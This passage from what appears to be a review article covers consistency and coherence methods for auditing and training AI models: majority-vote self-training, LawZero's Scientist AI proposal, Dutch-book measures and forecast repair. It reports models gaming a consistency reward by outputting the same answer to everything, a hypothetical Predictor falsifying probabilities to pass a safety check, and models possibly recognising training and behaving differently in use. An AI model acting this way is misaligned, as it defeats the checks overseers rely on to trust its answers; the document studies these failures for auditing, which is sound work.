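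The developers of rate matching are cautious about adding any consistency training to the standard process of aligning models. They argue that whatever pressure made a model sycophantic will still be there, and that a model under both pressures may learn to look consistent on the training and test prompts while staying sycophantic elsewhere. For now, they would train a separate copy for consistency and compare it with the main model. If the two behave differently on a test, the main model may have been reacting to signs that it was being tested. This uses consistency training to audit the model that people use, without changing it.

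### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues did this with mathematics problems, without using the correct answers. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, and a program finds the most common final answer. Solutions that reach it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

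Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader mathematics test. In both cases it had trained on the test questions, but without their answers. On graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The trained models could also beat the majority vote of the model they started from, because the vote improves during training.

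Rewarding solutions that match the most common answer can give most of them the correct reward even when that answer is wrong. If 10 of 64 solutions agree on a wrong answer and the other 54 are wrong in various ways, those 54 correctly earn nothing. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake most of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

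*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this error from bad luck in sampling. If a problem has two plausible answers and the model gives the wrong one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins a majority vote of five samples about 32% of the time, but a vote of 65 about 5% of the time. If the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

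With enough training, a model's answers can agree with one another without being accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used the same reward on three sets of mathematics problems. On two of them, the best results matched those from training on the true answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

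Shafayat and colleagues point out that this perfectly solves the task the reward defines, since a model that always gives the same answer is always consistent. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a stranger version in a smaller model trained on science questions. In one response, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to an unrelated physics problem, and it earned full reward both times.

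A tester who checked such a model for errors by repeating the same question would find no disagreement. Reading the model's reasoning would reveal the fault in the sugar example, but not where the model writes random text. Agreement can also become less informative well before a model collapses. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked agreement among a model's answers during training and found that it rose much faster under majority voting than under training on true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. Agreement had been a rough measure of the model's confidence, but it no longer served that purpose once the model was trained to produce it.

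Comparing answers across different problems would expose a model that answers 0 to everything, but not one that has learned a different wrong answer to each problem. To catch the second kind, developers need some problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of these was enough to show when to stop training, before accuracy fell.

Newer methods try to delay the collapse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, and another that also requires agreement across related questions and with a slowly updated copy of the model. According to the survey, such safeguards make a model less likely to confirm its own errors, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

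## Predictors trained to give coherent probabilities: the Scientist AI proposal

When training rewards only agreement, a model can earn the reward even if its answers are wrong. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a more demanding target. The model should give the coherent set of probabilities that follows, by Bayes' rule, from a stated starting point and the evidence. Bengio and his colleagues outlined this system, called the Scientist AI, in 2025 and published a formal safety argument for it in 2026. Their proposal is the strongest case for building coherence in, because they expect the same training to make answers accurate and discourage deception.

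### A Predictor and an Explainer

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want a highly intelligent system with few affordances and no goals of its own. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

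The training target is a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every candidate theory of how the world works before any data come in. It then raises the probability of the theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the rest. The posterior probability of a claim is the average of its probabilities under each theory, weighted by the theories' updated probabilities. Every answer comes from the same distribution, so the answers can't contradict one another.

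Before training, LawZero would sort its data into observed facts, such as measurements and proofs, and "communication acts", which record who said what, where and when. The sentence "the Earth is flat" would enter the data as a record that a particular source made the claim. That record is true even though the claim is false, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely the claim itself is to be true. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if people flooded the internet with flat-Earth claims, the system would learn more about those people without necessarily treating their claims as true.

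A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes that might be relevant to a question. The Predictor then gives the probability of each cause, and of the claim with and without that cause. The Explainer can propose misleading causes without doing much harm, because the Predictor assigns their probabilities.

The Predictor can therefore reach an answer directly or through hidden causes, and the law of total probability requires the two answers to match. Take the claim that a program will leak customer data, and let the hidden cause be a back door in its code. If the back door has a probability of 0.3, and a leak has a probability of 0.9 with it and 0.2 without it, then the probability of a leak must be

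0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

If the direct answer is 0.55, the residual in log-odds is log(0.55/0.45) − log(0.41/0.59) = 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56. LawZero's training objective would penalise such residuals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires the objective to be zero when every answer equals the posterior and positive otherwise, but leaves the exact formula to the system's developers.

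### Why a false answer would be costly

If a Predictor gives the leak a probability of only 0.05 so that the program passes a safety check, and its other answers stay the same, the residual grows to 2.58. Changing only one of those other answers can't close the gap. Even if the Predictor gave a leak through the back door zero probability, the total would still be 0.14. It would have to falsify at least two answers, for example by giving the back door a probability of 0.03 and a leak without it 0.02. Those numbers also affect other answers, such as whether similar programs have back doors, so the Predictor would have to falsify those too or leave a contradiction that training penalises.

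LawZero also wants to remove the motive for deception. It gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then throws the game. The forecast is accurate because the footballer caused the loss. To avoid rewarding this, LawZero requires "consequence invariance", which means that training must never reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or might cause, in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as choosing among saved versions by how accurate they proved after release.

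The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. In training, it answers questions of the form "if the system were to output q, what would the probability of this event be?" for various values of q. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

The system can use those forecasts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, and it withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. For example, if a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer carries a 30% chance of serious harm, the system returns "no prediction". The same check could block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

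### What LawZero has proved

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves that the ideal posterior is consequence-invariant. This means that if we swap future outcomes that the prior treats as interchangeable, the posterior's answers swap with them, so the posterior doesn't favour one of those outcomes over another.

The paper also shows that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people actually ask. For instance, the share of questions on which the Predictor assigns a probability above 95% while the posterior assigns one below 90% shrinks to zero.

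The main theorem concerns Predictors that have not yet converged. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Now sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are random, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

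probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because the overall probability is a weighted average of the shares in the bands, and no share exceeds C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and the paper argues that they are but doesn't establish it.

LawZero expects R to be small because a complicated harm requires many wrong safety judgments that all serve the same plan. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which can happen only if the guardrail misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each user. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

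The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the number depends heavily on that assumption. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors treated flattery as harmless, and that one misconception produced all 10,000 errors, R would be at least 1%. With C at 1,000, the bound would be at least 10, which gives no assurance because a probability can't exceed 1. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors follow patterns that many Predictors share and that raise training loss only slightly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

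The argument for a small C is that training uses no direct information about consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, harm from honest ignorance, or agents that developers build around the Predictor.

### How coherent current models are without this training

Potash tested whether seven frontier models already obey the law of total probability without LawZero's training. Each item gave a model records from which to infer a hidden fact, as in the textile plant example. Some items supplied every number, while others used only words such as "usually". Potash knew the true probabilities, so he could measure coherence and accuracy separately. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, and the main comparison used 90 items.

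He asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate noise from persistent incoherence. Residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 would suggest a persistent gap of about 0.4, whereas 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average to zero and look like noise. Because an average of three answers still contains some noise, he also subtracted an estimate of that noise.

| Model | Average residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Correlation of residual with error |
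|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The middle two columns give extra weight to large gaps, so their values can exceed the average residual. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. Potash found statistically clear persistent incoherence in Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, at a much lower level, GPT. The incoherence varied mostly from item to item, so developers couldn't remove it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help: GPT was less incoherent than DeepSeek but used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer,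 compared with DeepSeek's 16,900 or so.

In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with a residual of at most 0.1, although GPT and Opus had very few large residuals. Part of this relationship is mechanical, because if two estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.56, at least one must be off by 0.28 or more. The residual doesn't show which estimate is further off. When the residual was large, the total implied by the components was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

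This matters for the Explainer because LawZero hopes that reasoning through hidden causes will improve the Predictor's answers. Across all of Potash's cases, the total calculated from the components beat the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. The extra step doesn't help by itself, but it might if the Predictor were trained to estimate the components well, as LawZero proposes.

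The models' probabilities for the possible states of a hidden fact typically summed to 1 within 0.02, and residuals were tiny when the prompt supplied all the numbers for a calculation. Residuals were largest when a model had to judge a claim with several parts from verbal descriptions, averaging 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. A tester who checked only that probabilities sum to 1 would have missed these failures.

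### What the prior and the data leave out

A perfectly coherent Predictor can still be wrong if it starts from a bad prior. Suppose two Predictors assign prior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 to the back door existing, and both see evidence that is four times as likely if the back door exists as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule takes the first to 0.80 and the second to 0.04. Both are coherent, so we can't choose between them by checking for contradictions.

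LawZero replies that the prior should be broad, with a preference for simpler accounts, and that enough informative data will correct it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that the prior gives some weight to a correct model of the world and that the data eventually reveal what matters about it. The paper leaves open whether any finite dataset contains enough information about the relevant hazards. Its safety theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so the guarantee doesn't cover a hazard that the posterior doesn't reflect.

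An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), describes a more cautious way to use a posterior. If one theory has a probability of 0.9 and predicts a 1% chance of harm, and another has a probability of 0.1 and predicts 60%, the average is about 7%. The guardrail would act on the 60% unless the second theory were too implausible to take seriously. This helps protect against harm when known theories disagree about the risk, but not against a hazard that none of them includes.

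The Predictor might also learn the wrong meaning for "this claim is true", such as "people would say this claim is true", and so become a human simulator. LawZero replies that the wrong meaning would fit the data badly, because it would have to agree with measurements, proofs, translations and contradictory testimony. This is less persuasive on subjects where nearly all the evidence is human testimony. LawZero treats its reply as an assumption that needs testing. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system might withhold what it knows but wouldn't lie, and that this is enough for safety.

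### From the ideal posterior to a trained network

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a problem of this size, so a real Predictor will only approximate it. A Predictor can have a low average loss and still make a few dangerous errors. If the loss is the average squared error over a million questions, a Predictor that is off by 0.01 on every question has a loss of 0.0001. Another that is perfect except on 100 safety questions, where it is off by 0.9, has a lower loss, 0.000081.

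LawZero would therefore give safety questions a minimum share of the training weight. If that share were 10%, and the 100 questions made up a tenth of it, the second Predictor's loss would rise to 0.0081. The minimum share helps only with harms the designers have thought to specify.

For readers who doubt that C is small, the paper argues more simply that, with enough computation, the trained system becomes as safe as the ideal posterior behind its guardrail. This argument doesn't show that the system is safe partway through training. It also requires the ideal system to be safe over its whole period of use. The guardrail can't ensure this by checking each answer, because many small risks, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

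### The residual as target and as test

Training on the residual could also make the residual less useful for finding errors. In the back-door example, the direct answer was 0.55 and the components implied 0.41. If 0.41 is correct, training should lower the direct answer. But it could instead close the gap by raising the probability of the back door from 0.3 to 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The residual would then be zero, but the direct answer would be as wrong as before, and the estimate for the back door would also be wrong.

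LawZero's full objective should discourage this, because it rewards answers for matching the posterior, not just for agreeing with each other. But where the data contain little evidence about back doors, training may only weakly correct the estimate. A large residual would still prove that something was wrong, since the mechanical relationship holds for any model. A small residual would be less reassuring than in Potash's experiment, where developers had not trained the models specifically to make it small.

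Auditors would need other evidence, such as problems with known answers that developers kept out of training. LawZero also suggests comparing answers across paraphrases and translations, inspecting the Explainer's proposed causes, and searching for dangerous Predictors.

These proposals have not yet been tested on a trained Predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from one. It listed an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in which researchers disturbed a model's activations for one sentence and asked it which sentence they had altered. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique used in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could recognise when it is being trained. A Predictor with that ability could in principle give honest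 answers during training and different ones in use.

In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

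## Forecasts: detecting and repairing incoherent probabilities

Forecasting lets researchers try both audits and repairs on the same answers. They can't score a probability forecast until the outcome is known, which may take years, but they can immediately check whether it contradicts the same forecaster's answers to related questions. Once the outcomes are known, they can see whether repairing the contradictions also made the forecasts more accurate.

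### Why an incoherent forecaster must lose

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its negation, and will trade at those prices. An arbitrageur, a trader who looks for riskless profits, sells her one ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. The forecaster pays 60 cents for each ticket and collects $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that an arbitrageur can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if the set is incoherent.

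Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the sure loss as a measure of incoherence. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if that event happens in possible outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrageur chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The measure is the largest profit that the arbitrageur can guarantee,

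ℓ = max over stakes of [min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)],

where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. In the example, the arbitrageur stakes half a unit against each event and makes 0.10. This number has a second meaning. It is the smallest amount by which a repair can get away with moving the probability that it moves most. Here, both probabilities have to move by 0.10, to 0.5.

The same calculation works for larger sets of forecasts. One model in the tests gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in a range just below zero, 0.3833 that it would fall in a range just above zero, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is less than the third. An arbitrageur who bets a third of a unit on each part and a third against the whole gains 0.011 in every outcome.

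Forecasters who never bet should still care about coherence because it affects accuracy. If the event happens, the squared errors of the two 0.6 forecasts are 0.16 and 0.36, for a total Brier score of 0.52. If it doesn't happen, the errors swap and the total is the same. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 gives a lower, and so better, total of 0.50 either way. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better total score whatever happens, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way. The theorem holds for any continuous scoring rule under which forecasters expect their best score by stating their real probabilities. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) describes a later extension to rules that don't simply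 add up the scores of separate events, and weakens the continuity condition.

For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. Plotted as a point, the two forecasts can be compared with the possible outcomes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts lie on the line between the outcomes. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off this line, and the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both outcomes. Moving to the nearest coherent point lowers the total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.02.

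The guarantee covers the total score, not the score of each forecast. If the event happens, the score for the event worsens from 0.16 to 0.25 and the score for the negation improves from 0.36 to 0.25, so a user who asked only the first question is worse off. On average, the repair helps her only if the event's true chance is below 55%, and she can't tell from the two forecasts whether it is.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that coherent forecasts are good. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against him, and no rival forecast beats his in every possible outcome.

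### Checking answers that nobody can mark

The idea of auditing AI systems this way comes largely from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to find mistakes in systems that outperform anyone who might check their work, as chess engines already do. An engine scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same.

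Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level, changed its score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In one position from a master-level game, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but after Black played the move Leela recommended, the estimate fell to 0%. An amateur can see that at least one evaluation in each pair must be wrong.

Giving Leela eight times as much search cut the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

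Fluri and colleagues then tried the method on forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-4, then the leading model, sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse, which is impossible. In 10.9% of pairs, the probabilities it gave to an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, the older GPT-3.5-turbo denied a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

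They also tested a simple repair, telling GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large negation errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A tester who measured only negation errors would have thought the model had become more coherent in general.

### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether such an audit can predict accuracy before the outcomes are in. They also measure incoherence by an arbitrageur's guaranteed profit, but their arbitrageur trades with a market maker who adjusts the price as the trades come in. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its negation, the profit is

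V = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

For the pair of 0.6s, the arbitrageur moves both prices to 0.5. If the event happens, the arbitrageur loses log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the first price and gains log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the second, for a profit of 0.041. The profit is the same if the event doesn't happen. For sums equally far from 1, the profit is larger when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both sums are off by 0.1, but the profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

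Paleka and colleagues used a program to turn each forecasting question into sets of related ones, and asked the model each question separately. They ran ten checks on eight language models, most of them both with and without written reasoning. The table shows how closely the forecasters' violations correlated with their Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

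| Check | Rule | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
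| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

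Only one check reached a correlation of 0.9, and only on one set of questions. Negation, the simplest check, was useful on the market questions, but its correlation had the wrong sign on the news questions. The best checks involved conditional probabilities, which a model can't get right just by making two numbers add up to 1. The expected-evidence rule, which also underlies the hidden-cause checks discussed earlier, did poorly here. However, its correlation on the market questions rose to 0.77 under a second measure, which compares each violation with the expected random noise, so the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of check.

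Some of the link surely reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.55 with results on the ten checks together and 0.38 with errors on MMLU, the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier. The checks therefore tracked forecasting accuracy somewhat better than a measure of general knowledge did. The sample of forecasters was small, and all are now old. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on events that resolve by 2028, which testers can use to compare current models without waiting for the outcomes.

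### What the audit finds in newer models

Andrews and Sarkar applied their measure to fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and answered 14 separate questions about the next day's return, covering four ranges and their combinations. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making Mistral's forecasts coherent would therefore have required moving at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points.

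The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because daily stock returns are hard to predict. The two rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, the researchers could tell 101 apart by coherence and only 32 by accuracy. Some of the models may have seen the returns in training, which would inflate their accuracy scores but wouldn't make them incoherent.

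GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark. In one version, the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. In others, the user mentioned that they had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. The worst of these remarks raised incoherence roughly tenfold. Averaging five answers barely helped, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases.

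Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. This helps someone who wants a coherent set of forecasts, but auditors still need separate prompts, as they did when comparing rival answers to one question. Users who ask one question each would still get conflicting forecasts.

The direction of the errors can also be informative. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance that a plan would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. For 14 models, the sum exceeded 100% by an average of 4 to 17 points, depending on the model. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was below 100% by 5 and 8 points, respectively. The error disappeared when the prompt stated the true rate.

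Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimism and a sum below 100% pessimism. The sum alone can't establish either, because a model that gives 70% to success and 45% to failure has the same sum as one that gives 45% to success and 70% to failure. An excess could equally come from overrating whatever event the question names. Cho and Koshiyama therefore also report the two averages separately.

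They then compared base models with the chat assistants made from them. The further training lowered the sum in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. The developers probably didn't intend either change.

### Repair by arithmetic

Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, which repairs its own answers. Given a question, it writes a related one, puts both to an underlying model, and reports the probability to which the arbitrageur would move the model's answer to the original question. If the model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, ArbitrageForecaster reports 0.5. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the repair made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, especially negation, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

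This result is consistent with the theorem because the theorem's guarantee includes the questions the program wrote for itself, while the accuracy test covered only the original ones.

Forecasts repaired this way can still fail the checks used to repair them. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Combining each answer with the next turns the first two into about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ. Repeating the process narrows the gap but quickly becomes expensive. Paleka and colleagues estimated that running all ten checks would cost about 2 cents per question for one round and $2,500 for four.

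As with the earlier repair of 0.7 and 0.6, we can't tell from the arithmetic which answer was wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, where a candidate has a forecast 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection, which moves the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, changes both to 45%, which makes the first forecast worse if 40% was right.

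Arithmetic repair can also shrink a bias while concealing what remains. Suppose a model tends to favour its maker's products, and a new product has a 60% chance of success. When asked about each outcome separately, the model gives an 80% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. An auditor can see that these add up to 120%. Projection changes them to 70% and 30%, which halves the error about success, but the total no longer reveals that anything is wrong.

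### Repair that reads the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues argue that a repair should use the evidence behind each forecast. Their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with news search, explains each probability it gives. For every question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones: the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 answers them all separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group, including the explanations, and gives a new probability for each question.

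The researchers trained the smaller model on three penalties of roughly equal weight: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, the size of the remaining contradictions, and the distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. They tested the system on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, after all the training questions had resolved. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, so larger reductions are better.

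| Method | Brier score | Negation errors | Errors in sets that should sum to 1 | Errors in chains of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −89% | −90% | −83% |
| Full method, no explanations | −2.7% | −85% | −87% | −79% |
| Full method, no penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −67% | −37% |
| Trained on ten answers to the same question, no related questions | −8.9% | −72% | −57% | −50% |
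| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −76% | −21% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods tied on coherence, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate than before, so a developer could not have chosen between them by coherence alone. GPT-5.1 received the questions, its earlier probabilities and the rules, but not its earlier explanations. It satisfied every rule, evidently without working out which forecasts were wrong.

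The explanations contributed most to accuracy. Without them, the trained model gained 2.7%, about the same as projection. Removing either the penalty for contradictions or the related questions changed the Brier score too little to distinguish from chance, and so did replacing the whole method with an average of ten forecasts. The accuracy gain seems to have come mainly from training on real outcomes and reading the evidence, while the penalty and the related questions made the forecasts more coherent. Yuan and colleagues stress that only the full method achieved large gains in both accuracy and coherence.

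In their data, GPT-5.1's Brier score before projection was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negations, whereas a coherent forecaster would score the same on both. When its two answers conflicted, the answer to the original question therefore deserved more trust on average, but projection moves both by the same amount.

### Training on the sure loss

Developers can also use the arbitrageur's profit as a training penalty, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes. Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing how events turn out, so a model could train on forecasts of events that won't resolve for decades.

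*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason why ordinary training leaves incoherence for such a penalty to correct. Suppose the training texts are evenly split on a claim, but texts in one style assert it 80% of the time and texts in another assert it 20% of the time. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when a user writes in the first style and 0.2 in the second. If the model trades at these probabilities, an arbitrageur can sell it a $1 bet on the claim for 80 cents, buy the bet back for 20 cents and keep 60 cents. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

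Dragonevskiy trained small models against an arbitrageur and cut their losses on negation pairs about a hundredfold. But in half of the first runs, the models collapsed into giving coherent but uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented this. A model with 7 billion parameters had near-zero incoherence, but it was also almost certain of most of its answers, so some of its coherence probably came from overconfidence.

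Training a model for accuracy seems to improve its coherence more readily than the reverse. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on the outcomes of forecasts and found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks. Yuan and colleagues' version without a penalty for contradictions still removed between a third and two-thirds of them. ArbitrageForecaster, which worked directly on coherence, did not reliably improve accuracy.

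### Giving incoherent experts less weight

Organisations that consult several human experts face a similar problem, because experts contradict themselves as well as each other. In 2008 Joel Predd and three colleagues proposed combining such experts' forecasts by looking for a coherent set of probabilities as close as possible to all of them. The method can therefore be used even when experts are incoherent or skip questions.

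In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked each forecaster extra, logically related questions and repaired each person's answers separately to remove contradictions. They then averaged the repaired answers, giving more weight to people whose original answers had needed less repair. These weighted averages were more accurate than unweighted averages.

Suppose Ann gives 0.7 to an event and 0.3 to its negation, while Ben gives 0.5 and 0.9. Ann's answers need no repair, and projection changes Ben's to 0.3 and 0.7. A simple average of the repaired forecasts for the event is 0.5. If Ben's contradiction reduces his weight to a third of Ann's, the average is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. The organisation uses the incoherence to judge how far to trust each person and still ends up with a coherent forecast. If Ben had repaired his own answers before submitting them, he would have received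 the same weight as Ann.

The weighting also favours an expert who answers 50% to everything or holds a firm misconception. The questions have to be far enough apart that people don't work out the second answer by subtracting the first from 1.

Developers could weight several language models in the same way if none of the models had already repaired its answers or been trained on the checks. For example, a negation check would give ArbitrageForecaster more weight than GPT-4o-mini, the model that supplies its forecasts, even though ArbitrageForecaster is not reliably more accurate.

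## Factual errors: detection by comparing repeated answers

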